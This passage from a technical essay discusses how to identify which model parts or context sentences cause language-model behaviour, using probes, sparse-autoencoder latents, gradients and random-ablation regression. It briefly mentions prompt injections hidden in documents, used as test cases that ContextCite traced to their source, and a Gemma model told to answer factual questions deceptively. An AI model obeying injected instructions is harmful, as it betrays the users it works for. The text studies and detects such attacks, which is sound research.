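A researcher could search for interactions by adding products of pairs of features as extra columns. The 134 million pairs would raise log p from 9.7 to 18.7 and roughly double the number of inputs required. Correlation is a bigger obstacle, because the product of two on-off latents that each fire on 5 per cent of inputs has a correlation of 0.22 with each of them, more than four times the coherence limit for ten influential features.

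### Regression coefficients as average gradients

Regression coefficients have a causal meaning for nonlinear behaviour if the features are Gaussian. Let F be the function that turns the features X into the behaviour. Its gradient ∇F(X) lists how fast the behaviour changes as each feature increases, starting from the input X. Stein's lemma states that for Gaussian X with covariance matrix Σ,

cov(X, F(X)) = Σ · E[∇F(X)]

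If Σ has full rank, multiplying by its inverse gives

β = Σ⁻¹ cov(X, Y) = E[∇F(X)]

where β holds the coefficients of a regression on all the features with unlimited data. F can be any smooth function that does not grow too fast, and Y can also contain noise that averages zero at every X. For example, if x is standard normal and Y = x³, the regression slope is 3. The gradient, 3x², also averages 3.

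A feature can affect the output even when its average gradient is zero. For Y = x1·x2 with independent standard Gaussian features, the gradient with respect to x1 is x2, which averages zero. The same holds for x2, so both coefficients are zero. The average absolute gradient is about 0.8 and would show the effect.

Real activations do not meet the lemma's conditions. Suppose a latent x equals 5 on 5 per cent of inputs and 0 on the rest, and Y = tanh(x). The regression slope is 0.2, the slope of the line between the two points, but the average gradient is 0.95 because tanh is steep at 0, where most inputs lie, and almost flat at 5. The sample covariance matrix also lacks full rank whenever there are fewer prompts than activation coordinates. Finally, the lemma describes a regression on all the features, while OMP fits only those it has selected. If a selected feature correlates with an omitted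 one, its coefficient includes part of the omitted feature's effect.

Nonlinearity also invalidates the error probabilities. Joseph's theorems require noise that is independent of X, but in the Gaussian product example the misfit ε is x1·x2, which tends to be larger when x1 is far from zero. The OMP statistic for x1 therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.73 instead of 1. In large samples it exceeds the threshold of 6.2 with a probability of about 3 in 10,000, while the theorem's bound for one column is 7 in a billion.

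The guarantee still holds for an unrelated Gaussian feature in this example because the feature is independent of the misfit. It may not hold for irrelevant latents that depend on the misfit, such as the earlier one that fires only when two influential latents fire together.

### What observational data leave undetermined

Guo and colleagues ask whether data from ordinary runs of a model can determine the effect of an intervention at all. Their target is intervention attribution, the first-order effect of a specified change to the activations, averaged over prompts:

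α(Δ) = E[ Δ(H)ᵀ ∇F(H) ]

Here H is the activation at every token position after the first, F(H) is the model's output and Δ(H) is the change made to H. Steering adds a fixed multiple of a latent's decoder direction. Ablation subtracts whatever the latent contributes, so the size of the change depends on how strongly the latent fires. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient, which a researcher can use to compute every latent's attribution.

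A case with two prompts shows why the data do not determine α. Let the activations be h1 and h2, and let v be a direction of length 1 at right angles to h1 − h2. Compare F with

F_t(h) = F(h) + t · vᵀ(h − h1)

The added term is zero at both prompts, so F and F_t produce the same outputs on the data. But if a researcher moves the activation a distance ε along v, the attributions for F and F_t differ by εt, and t can be any number. Therefore, no statistic computed from the two prompts can determine the size or even the sign of the effect. Guo and colleagues extend this result to any number of prompts. The data do not determine the attribution if the average change in activation has a component outside the span of the differences between observed activations. This limit applies to correlations, probe coefficients, knockoff scores and the set of features that OMP returns.

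A researcher with access to the network can go beyond such data by using gradients, which differ between F and F_t, and weights, which also contain information about effects. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) choose latents without activation data. They multiply each decoder direction by the matrix that converts the final activation into logits, to find the tokens that the latent should promote. In 16 tests on two models, they found that in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, removing a chosen latent changed the logit of its top token more than removing a comparable latent did. They ran the test on the prompt that activates each chosen latent most, where the effect is probably largest.

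How much the result matters for OMP depends on the number of prompts. Guo and colleagues compare prompts only within groups that share a task, an answer and a length in tokens. No group in their evaluation has more than eleven prompts, so the observed differences span at most ten dimensions. They report that more than 99.9 per cent of the length of a steering change typically lies outside this span. The small groups account for most of that figure, because even a random direction in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B would have about 99.8 per cent of its length outside a given ten-dimensional span. With tens of thousands of varied prompts, the span could fill the whole space.

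Even data that spanned the space would not determine the gradient of a nonlinear function. For a latent x that is always 0 or 1, F(x) = x and F(x) = x + c·x(1 − x) give the same outputs but have different gradients. If the latent fires on 5 per cent of inputs, the average gradients are 1 and 1 + 0.9c. Because the latent takes both values naturally, observational data can reveal the effect of switching it off, but not the effect of changing its value slightly.

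### Why a probe and an intervention disagree

A regression does imply a prediction about an intervention. The researcher multiplies each coefficient by the average change that the intervention makes to that feature and adds up the results. Guo and colleagues call the total the probe-implied change, ρ, and prove that its difference from the attribution has exactly three parts:

ρ − α = s + c − e

- The Stein residual s is the error from using a regression slope in place of the average gradient. It vanishes if F is linear or the activations are Gaussian with a full-rank covariance matrix.
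- The omitted-variable term c arises because other parts of the activation usually vary together with the probed feature, while the intervention changes only some of them.
- The edit-gradient covariance e arises when the size of the change and the model's sensitivity vary together across prompts. It is zero for steering, where the change is fixed.

Guo and colleagues give a small example of each. The table adds the actual effect of the full change, which follows from the formulas.

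| Data and behaviour | Change | Probe-implied change | Attribution | Actual effect | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is 1 or −1, Y = x³ | Add 1 to x | 1 | 3 | 4 | Stein residual |
| x1 and x2 always equal, Y = x2 | Add 1 to x1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Omitted variable |
| x is 0 or 2, Y = x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Edit-gradient covariance |

In the third example, the probe predicts the effect of ablation exactly, while the attribution is twice the true effect. This is because ablation moves the latent to zero, a value the data include, but the gradient gives only the slope at the starting point. The gradient is much further off in the tanh example, where removing the latent when it fires lowers Y by 1, as the regression predicts, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.0009. Attribution is therefore also an approximation, and researchers have to check it against real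 ablations.

OMP can reduce the omitted-variable term compared with ranking features one at a time, because it fits the selected features together. It does not correct for other token positions or for reconstruction error that the table leaves out, and it does not address the other two terms. The identity is exact only for probes that are linear in the activations. Latent values are not linear in the activations because the encoder applies a threshold, so for OMP on latents the three terms describe kinds of error and do not form an exact sum.

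### Tests on four language models

Guo and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one SAE per model. They wrote 8,828 prompts for eleven tasks, such as completing "The capital of France is" or adding two numbers. The behaviour was the log-probability of the correct answer. They selected latents on 80 per cent of the prompts, mostly using FDFI, an observational measure of importance designed for correlated features. They used the other prompts to compare predictions with interventions.

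In one test, the researchers slightly steered the latents that had the largest probe coefficients. The gradient had the right sign and was closer to the measured effect than the probe coefficient in all 380 cases. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. This test mostly confirms that a gradient predicts the effects of small steps, since the median change in the answer's probability was below 0.1 per cent. In a more informative test with larger steps, the researchers added each FDFI-selected latent's maximum activation. The gradient still had the right sign in about 95 to 98 per cent of cases, compared with 65 to 83 per cent for the coefficient. At five times that step, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half its own size in most cases.

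They also ablated the FDFI-selected latents one at a time and compared each measured effect with the predictions for that prompt. The correlations are averages over tasks.

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation with effect, gradient | Correlation with effect, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
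| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

Guessing would give the right sign half the time, but the probe did worse because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe uses only the activation at the final token, so it predicts no effect for a latent that is inactive there. Of the 756 combinations of latent and task tested, 548 had a more than negligible attribution, and in 213 of those the latent was inactive at the final token on every prompt. In the 331 combinations where the probe and the gradient both predicted a more than negligible change, their signs agreed 66 per cent of the time. The probe is still a poor guide in those cases, but much of its low score comes from using only the final token. Recording each latent's maximum over the prompt, as Nourbakhsh and colleagues did in their table, would avoid some of this problem.

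The small groups also make the probe coefficients noisy, since three prompts barely determine a slope. Guo and colleagues tested whether noise could explain the gap in size between coefficient and attribution, and found a statistically significant gap in 227 of the 756 combinations. There is less evidence that the signs differ. The coefficient and the attribution were both significantly different from zero in 141 combinations, and had opposite signs in 27 of those.

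Pooling all the prompts for a task would reduce the noise but change what the probe measures. Typically, 63 to 82 per cent of a pooled coefficient came from differences between groups of prompts with different answers or lengths. OMP on a pooled table could likewise select latents that identify the answer instead of those that make the model more confident in it.

A further experiment compared selection rules. Each rule chose up to ten latents per task, and the researchers ablated each set as a whole on held-out prompts. The table gives the average absolute effect on the answer's log-probability, in standard deviations.

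| Selection rule | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 0.31 |
| FDFI | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Class-mean difference | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Correlation | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Probe coefficient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Attribution beat correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. Attribution had an advantage because it chose the set with the largest predicted effect, and the experiment measured that effect. The result for FDFI is more favourable to observational selection. FDFI did better than attribution on Gemma 2 2B, and the overall difference between the two was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for variation between tasks. But FDFI used more prompts to select its latents than the other rules did.

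### Latents aligned with a truth probe

Tiwari and colleagues compared two rankings of 16,384 latents in an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The model judged factual statements after being told to answer deceptively. One ranking was by how closely each latent's decoder direction aligned with a probe for truth. The other was by the average absolute gradient of the True-False margin with respect to each latent's value.

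The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 latents, against 0.6 expected by chance. The overlap stayed between 11 and 14 per cent for lists of 16 to 200 latents. The researchers then removed three groups of latents of equal size: those near the top of both rankings (shared), those that only the probe ranked highly, and random ones. The table shows how often the model's answer flipped.

| Test | Latents per group | Shared | Probe-only | Random |
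|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 16 | 13.0% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| Average of five resamples | 23 | 10.5% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Held-out statements | 28 | 12.2% | 8.5% | 1.0% |

With 54 shared latents, the flip rate in the main experiment rose to 27 per cent. The difference between shared and probe-only latents was smaller on held-out statements, where the researchers ranked latents on one half of the data and ablated them on the other. In a single split with 800 test statements, ablating shared latents flipped about 98 answers, compared with about 68 for probe-only latents. Ablating probe-only latents still flipped answers eight times as often as ablating random ones, so it would be too strong to call them mere readouts.

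A high gradient was not enough either, since removing the 16 latents with the largest average gradients flipped only 5.4 per cent of answers. This ranking does not account for how strongly a latent fires, and removing an inactive latent changes nothing, even if its gradient is large. Guo and colleagues' attribution for ablation avoids this problem by multiplying the gradient by the change in the latent's activation.

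The shared latents pushed the model towards answering "True", and removing them did not make it more honest. In one test with 800 statements, 86 of the 90 answers that flipped changed from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. As the researchers removed more of the shared latents, the flip rate peaked at 31 per cent with 96 removed, then fell to 10 per cent with all 126 removed, because the latents removed later pushed the answer the other way.

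### SHAP scores and supposed reasoning features

SHAP divides a classifier's prediction among its inputs. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied it to a classifier that predicts the sentiment of film-review sentences from SAE latents in GPT-2 Small. They steered 116 latents one at a time and measured how far the language model's output shifted between "wonderful" and "awful".

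For a linear classifier, the size of a latent's SHAP score had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the size of the latent's effect. For a small neural-network classifier, SHAP and two gradient-based scores correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. Their agreement is weak evidence about the language model, because all three scores explain the classifier.

The average SHAP scores had no detectable relation to the direction of the effects, but the experiment's design made this likely. With a linear classifier, a latent's average score is its coefficient times the difference between its mean on the evaluation sentences and its mean on 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the sign of that difference is mostly chance. The classifier's raw coefficients avoid this problem, and their rank correlation with the signed effects was 0.41. In this experiment, observational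 coefficients therefore contained some information about the direction of causal effects.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied latents that fire more strongly on reasoning text than on other text. In each of 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents with the largest standardised difference in mean activation between the two kinds of text. Inserting a few words or short phrases into non-reasoning text activated 45 to 90 per cent of them. They then had a language model write counterexamples for 248 of the remaining latents, and none of these latents passed as a genuine reasoning feature.

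A latent failed if the language model could find both non-reasoning text that activated it and paraphrased reasoning that didn't, so even a latent that usually distinguished reasoning from other text could fail. These tests covered only what activates a latent, but a small steering experiment measured effects on the output. Amplifying each of three top latents lowered the model's score on a set of hard science questions from 38 per cent to between 14 and 33 per cent. The lowest score is worse than guessing among four options, which suggests that steering damaged the model's answers in general. An intervention on a latent can therefore change behaviour without confirming the label a researcher has given it.

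### Observational selection as a shortlist

None of these studies selects latents with OMP, so they do not show how often the latents OMP selects cause the behaviour. The closest methods are the correlation rule that Guo and colleagues tested and the L1-penalised fits in the other papers. OMP would first select the same latent that the correlation rule ranks highest, given the same standardised table.

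Supporters of observational selection can reply that it only has to suggest candidates for interventions to test, a use that Guo and colleagues accept. This can greatly reduce the number of model runs. Ablating 16,384 latents one at a time on 1,000 prompts takes about 16 million runs, while ablating a shortlist of 200 takes 200,000.

The overlap figures from Tiwari and colleagues partly support the reply. The 200 latents most aligned with the probe include 22 of the 200 with the largest gradients, about nine times as many as a random list would. This shortlist can help a researcher find some important latents quickly, but it misses the other 178 high-gradient latents, so a latent's absence from it is weak evidence that the latent doesn't matter.

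The overlap may also understate the value of a shortlist, because the latents with the largest gradients flipped few answers when removed. Tiwari and colleagues also tried a selection method closer to sparse regression. They gave each latent a weight between 0 and 1 and fitted the weights, with an L1 penalty, so that the weighted latents reproduced the probe's output. Removing the top 16 latents from this method flipped 17.6 per cent of answers, compared with 12.1 per cent for the shared set and 6.1 per cent for the latents most aligned with the probe. The fit accounts for how strongly each latent fires, which probably explains much of the improvement.

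However, such a shortlist can depend on arbitrary settings. When Tiwari and colleagues varied the penalty in a logistic-regression probe, its training accuracy stayed at 98 per cent or higher. But the 30 latents with the largest weights under the strongest penalty had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.07 with the top 30 from the unpenalised fit.

Gradients offer a competing shortlist. On 1,000 prompts, 1,000 backward passes give an attribution for every latent in the pool, so saving computation is no reason to start with OMP. Combining the two shortlists can work better, as the latents on both flipped about twice as many answers as the top latents from either ranking alone. Guo and colleagues also used gradients to rank the latents that FDFI had already selected. When they steered each latent by its maximum activation, the gradient ranking correctly identified the latent with the largest response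 per unit of steering in 16 of 28 cases, compared with three for FDFI's own ranking and about three expected by chance.

Intervening on the selected features cannot find a feature that OMP missed. For example, if Y = x1·x2 and each feature is ±1, OMP selects no features, so there is nothing to test. The average attribution is also zero, and only the effects on individual prompts would reveal the two features.

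Testing candidates one at a time can also miss causes that act together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found three latents in Qwen3-1.7B whose labels concerned philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one latent did not disrupt unrelated tasks such as writing a recipe for tomato soup. When they suppressed all three at once, the model often produced recipes and repair instructions with placeholders where the content should be. A strict test for placeholder text flagged 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 after equally large changes in random directions. A researcher who tested each latent separately on these tasks would have rejected all three.

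## Random ablations as the regression design

Random ablations can estimate the effects of many parts of a model or its input at once. The parts can be sentences in a prompt, attention heads or SAE latents. The researcher switches off a random subset of them in each run, then regresses the output on X, the table of which parts were on in each run. Because the researcher draws X, nobody has to measure or assume how its columns correlate.

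### Fair masks meet the conditions on X

For each run, the researcher tosses a fair coin for each of p parts to decide whether it stays on, and sets m_j = 1 if part j is on and m_j = −1 if it is off. The list of p values, m, is called a mask, and each mask is one row of X. F(m) is the model's output under mask m. The prompt is the same in every run.

The tosses are independent, so the population coherence is exactly zero and the irrepresentable condition holds with ω = 0. The entries also meet the sub-Gaussian condition in Theorem 1, because

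E[exp(t·m_j)] = (e^t + e^(−t))/2 ≤ exp(t²/2)

for every t. Joseph gives ±1 entries as an example where the eigenvalue condition holds with high probability too. Columns still correlate by chance in a finite sample, but the theorem allows for that. Small changes to the design can break these properties. If exactly half of the parts are off in every run, for example, each pair of columns has a correlation of −1/(p − 1).

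The coefficients are average causal effects:

β_j = E[m_j F(m)] = ½ ( E[F | m_j = 1] − E[F | m_j = −1] )

The difference in brackets is the average change in the output when the researcher switches part j on, over all settings of the other parts. This holds for any function F because the coin toss for part j is independent of everything else that affects the output. A regression on observed features, by contrast, needs linearity or Gaussian features for its coefficients to have a causal meaning.

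Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of bounded variables, turns this into a certificate that requires no sparsity. Suppose the output is a probability between 0 and 1. The researcher estimates part j's average effect as twice the mean of m_j(F(m) − ½) over n runs. All p estimates are then within e of the true average effects, except with probability at most

2p · exp(−n e²/2)

With 100 parts, about 2,000 runs are enough for every estimate to be within 0.1 with probability 0.99, and 3,000 are enough with 16,384 latents. The certificate covers one prompt, but drawing a fresh prompt for each run can extend it to the average over a population of prompts. This works for heads and latents, which are the same on every prompt, but not for sentences.

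### ContextCite

*CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses random masks to find which sentences in a document led a language model to make a particular statement. For each run, it deletes each sentence with probability 1/2 and computes the probability p that the model would still generate the original statement. It converts p to a logit, log(p/(1 − p)), because a linear model can predict values below 0 or above 1. After at least 32 runs, it fits a linear model to the logits with the Lasso and uses each sentence's coefficient as its score.

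The method relies on sparsity. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant to a model's statement if removing that sentence alone changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. Llama-3-8B's statements usually had few relevant sentences, even in long documents.

ContextCite tests its scores in two ways on up to 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. The top-k drop removes the k highest-scoring sentences from the full document and measures the fall in the statement's log-probability. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) draws new random masks, sums the scores of the sentences each mask keeps, and measures the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities. With 32 masks, ContextCite's scores matched or beat those based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning, and removing sentences one at a time. Using up to 256 masks could improve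 the results further.

A high LDS shows that the scores predict what happens when about half of the document is missing. The top-k drop is better evidence about the behaviour the researcher started with, because it is measured from the full document. But it would not reveal an irrelevant sentence among the top k if the others caused a large drop.

Prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a document, are test cases with a known cause. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, and ContextCite gave the injected text the highest score in 90 of them. It did the same in 18 of 20 handwritten attacks on a smaller model, Phi-3-mini. These cases are easy for sparse regression because one source dominates.

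### How many sources 32 masks can support

Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain why 32 masks can be enough by citing a result that sparse regression with such masks needs on the order of k log d runs, where d is the number of sources and k is the number that matter. The constant is unspecified. If we use 2k log d as the threshold, each relevant source requires about 9.2 runs when d = 100, so 32 runs are enough for about three relevant sources. For the longest document in their datasets, which has 872 sentences, 32 runs are enough for about two.

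Even this is optimistic, because the threshold assumes weak noise and gives no error probability at n = 32. For an error probability of 1 per cent with 100 sources, Joseph's theorem requires more than 68 masks to find three sources in the best case. With one source, 32 masks can be enough, but only if its coefficient is nearly nine times the noise level, in which case the source would explain about 99 per cent of the variance.

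A guarantee against false selections is available at any sample size. Suppose some sources have no effect on the output under any mask. Their columns are then independent of the output and of all the other columns, so Joseph's argument with a hypothetical run applies to them without change. If OMP uses the threshold √(2(1 + a) log p) and stops after at most K picks, the probability that it selects any source with no effect is at most

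2K/p^a

The bound holds for any function F, however strongly the parts interact. For 100 sources, three picks and an error probability of 1 per cent, the threshold is 4.7. OMP would then select a source only if its correlation with the residual was at least about 0.83 with 32 masks, or 0.29 with 256 masks.

The Lasso in ContextCite uses a fixed penalty, so this error probability doesn't apply to its scores. With more masks than sources, a researcher could also fit all the coefficients by least squares, without assuming sparsity.

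### Learning the scores once

ContextCite needs at least 32 extra runs for each response it analyses. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduced AT2, which learns from random ablations once and then reuses the result. AT2 scores a source by a weighted sum of each head's attention to it while the model generates the statement, with a separate weight for each head.

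To learn the weights, the researchers ran 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 training examples, a total of 64,000 runs. They removed sources by preventing the model from attending to them. After this training, scoring a new statement took less than half the time of a single run.

The tests used 400 examples per dataset and measured the LDS and the drop after removing the top five sources. AT2 performed about as well as a separate regression fitted to many ablations of each example, and it worked nearly as well when its training examples came from a different kind of task. It also did well on Phi-3.5-mini, where weighting all heads equally gave poor scores. This suggests that attention is useful for identifying causes once a method has learned how much weight to give each head.

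However, the randomised experiment covered only the training examples. On a new document, the AT2 score only predicts the ablation effect, so neither Hoeffding's bound nor the OMP bound applies to it. A user who needs an error probability for one important statement still has to run new ablations on that document.

### Recovering interactions

Because the output has no measurement error, the misfit of a linear regression on masks consists entirely of interactions between parts. We can write any function of p on-off parts as

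F(m) = Σ_T c_T Π_{j∈T} m_j

where T ranges over all subsets of parts. The empty set gives the average output, single parts give the coefficients β_j, and larger sets give interactions. With fair masks, all these products are uncorrelated with one another and have variance 1 (except for the constant). The largest share of variance that a linear model can explain is therefore

Σ_j β_j² / Σ_{T≠∅} c_T²

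More masks improve the estimates of β_j but cannot raise this limit.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the two words are positive only in combination. SPEX searches for the few sets T with large coefficients without listing all 2^p sets. It designs the masks so that many small coefficients are added together with, ideally, one large one. Shifting the masks changes the sign of that large coefficient in a pattern that depends on which parts belong to T. An algorithm for decoding error-correcting codes then identifies T from the pattern.

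Kang and colleagues measured R² on 10,000 new random masks per example. On inputs too long for methods that list every interaction, SPEX explained the outputs up to 20 per cent better than methods that score each part separately. On a question-answering dataset, it also recovered more of the sentences human annotators marked as necessary than the other interaction methods did. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when interactions are not sparse, and they leave its theoretical analysis to future work.

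SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold by using a further regularity. When a set of parts has a large coefficient, the sets left after dropping one part usually do too. This was true for more than 80 per cent of the smaller sets in 20 examples from each of two tasks. ProxySPEX draws fair masks, fits the outputs with gradient-boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees), and reads the coefficients off the fitted trees.

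Across four datasets, ProxySPEX explained outputs on new masks about 15 to 25 per cent better than the Lasso. The Lasso stopped improving as the number of masks grew, as the formula above predicts when interactions matter. In simulations, the trees did worse on functions that were sparse but lacked the nested structure. Butler and colleagues chose the number of masks using results from compressed sensing that they describe as "not directly applicable", so their accuracy figures are measured but not guaranteed.

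They also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. In each of three groups of three layers, they set the outputs of random heads to zero and recorded accuracy on multiple-choice history questions. They then used the fitted models to decide which heads to remove. On separate test questions, Llama was more accurate after removing the heads chosen by ProxySPEX than after removing those chosen by the Lasso or the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, made up a larger share of the variance in later layers, so linear selection is likely to miss more there.

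OMP could also search for interactions if the researcher added products of pairs of columns to the table. For 100 parts, including all pairs gives 5,050 columns and raises log p from 4.6 to 8.5, so the number of runs needed would less than double for the same number of influential columns. Unlike the products of observed latents, these products are uncorrelated with the original columns. However, m₁ and m₂ determine m₁m₂, so the columns are no longer independent and Theorem 1 doesn't cover the enlarged table.

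### What the theorems do not cover

Even without the products, Joseph's results do not fully cover a regression on masks. Theorem 1 allows ±1 entries but requires every coefficient outside the influential set to be exactly zero. Theorem 4 allows many small coefficients, but only for Gaussian rows, because its proof treats uncorrelated variables as independent. That step is not valid for binary masks or latents.

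The misfit also depends on the masks, while both theorems require independent noise. If F contains the interaction m₁m₂, for example, this term is uncorrelated with every column, so it doesn't bias OMP towards a wrong part in large samples, whereas the misfit with observed latents can.

Fair masks also avoid the inflated OMP statistics that a product of two Gaussian features caused. With masks, m_j² always equals 1, so at the first step the statistic for a part with no average effect has a standard deviation of about 1, whatever the interactions are. This controls the statistic's typical size, but the theorem also needs a bound on the probability of extreme values, which this does not provide.

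The bound of 2K/p^a covers only parts that have no effect at all. It doesn't limit how often OMP selects a part with a tiny average effect, or one that acts only through interactions. Such a part lies outside the influential set but still affects the output. Selecting it is a harmless error for many purposes, but it would mislead a reader who takes the list as a ranking by average effect.

### Backups

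Two sentences in a document may state the same fact. Let x₁ and x₂ equal 1 if the sentence is present and 0 if it is absent, and suppose the model answers correctly if it has either one:

F = x₁ OR x₂

With fair masks, x₂ is absent half of the time, and in those runs adding x₁ changes F from 0 to 1. When x₂ is present, adding x₁ changes nothing. Each sentence therefore has an average effect of 0.5, but removing either one from the full document has no effect. In ±1 coding,

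F = ¾ + ¼m₁ + ¼m₂ − ¼m₁m₂

The linear part explains two-thirds of the variance. It predicts that removing one sentence from the full document will lower F by 0.5, when the true change is zero. It correctly predicts that removing both will lower F by 1.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues count relevant sentences by removing them one at a time, which has the opposite problem because both backups would be counted as irrelevant. They mention that their linear model is likely to fail when information is repeated. With r copies of a fact, each copy has an average effect of 1/2^(r−1), and a linear model explains r/(2^r − 1) of the variance. With five copies, these figures are 0.06 and 16 per cent, so the regression could miss every copy even though the answer depends entirely on the fact.

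Average effects also fail to distinguish backups from parts that are all required. If F = x₁ AND x₂, each part again has an average effect of 0.5, but removing either one from the intact model now lowers F by 1. Only the sign of the interaction differs, since the coefficient of m₁m₂ is +¼ instead of −¼. The effect of removing part j from the intact model is

F(intact) − F(intact without j) = 2 Σ_{T∋j} c_T

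which adds up all the coefficients that involve part j. For the OR example, this gives 2(¼ − ¼) = 0. Methods such as SPEX can therefore recover information that the linear coefficients lose, if they estimate the interactions accurately.

A part can also have an average effect of zero and still matter in every run, as in the earlier example Y = x1·x2. Butler and colleagues list a score called influence that detects such parts. The influence of part j is the sum of c_T² over all sets T that contain j. A researcher can estimate it by running the model on pairs of random masks that differ only in part j. The average squared difference between the two outputs is four times the influence.

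Whether two parts count as backups depends partly on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose the probability of the correct answer is 0.01 with neither of two sentences, 0.9 with one and 0.999 with both. The first sentence adds 0.89 to the probability and the second adds 0.099. In logits, the first adds 6.8 and the second adds 4.7, so their effects look much closer to additive. A linear model may therefore fit better on the logit scale, which ContextCite uses, but its coefficients then describe changes in logits, not probabilities.

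### Unnatural inputs

Heavy ablation can put a model in states that never occur in ordinary use. If a model has 100 parts and each mask removes each part with probability one half, a typical run is missing about 50 parts, and the chance that at least 90 remain is about 1 in 10¹⁷. The regression therefore provides almost no information about the model near its intact state unless we assume that effects measured under heavy ablation carry over.

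This objection is weaker for sentences than for internal parts, because a document with some sentences missing is usually still ordinary text. Deleting a sentence can still change the meaning of the rest, though. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that it can make a later "he" refer to a different person.

One remedy is to keep more parts on. If each part stays on with probability q, a part with one backup has an average effect of 1 − q, and a part that works only when nine others are also on has an average effect of q⁹.

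| Part | Half of parts on | 90 per cent on | Effect of removal from intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two backups | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| One of ten required parts | 0.002 | 0.39 | 1 |

Fair masks are good for finding the backup but almost useless for finding the ten required parts, because the behaviour hardly ever survives. With milder masks, the user can find the required parts but may miss the backup. The rate also affects the sample size in the guarantee. Masks with q = 0.9 are skewed, so the user has to scale the columns down to a variance of about 0.49 to meet the sub-Gaussian condition, and the factor of 1/λ_min³ is then at least about 8.

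For internal parts, the replacement value also matters. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways ablation can harm a model. Deletion removes information about the input that the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so later layers respond as if the input were different, or receive a combination of values that never occurred in training. Setting a head to zero can do both, and a regression on the masks cannot separate the two effects.

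Li and Janson address this problem by replacing the part with the constant that increases the loss least on average, which they find by gradient descent. They tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences where the model has to name the person who receives an object. For the median attention head or MLP block, the increase in loss was 11.1 per cent of the increase from setting the part to zero and 33 per cent of the increase from using its average value. All three replacements are constants that carry no information about the current input, so they attribute the extra loss from the other two to spoofing.

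These results concern parts removed one at a time. In a random-mask design, about half of the other parts are removed too, and a constant that is harmless in the otherwise intact model may work poorly alongside the other replacements. A researcher could choose all the constants together to minimise the average loss over random masks.

The choice of constant also changes what counts as a cause. If a head produces the same output on every prompt in a task, the best constant reproduces that output, so removing the head appears to have no effect, even if the model would fail with the head set to zero. The measured effect then reflects only how much the variation in the head's output between prompts matters.
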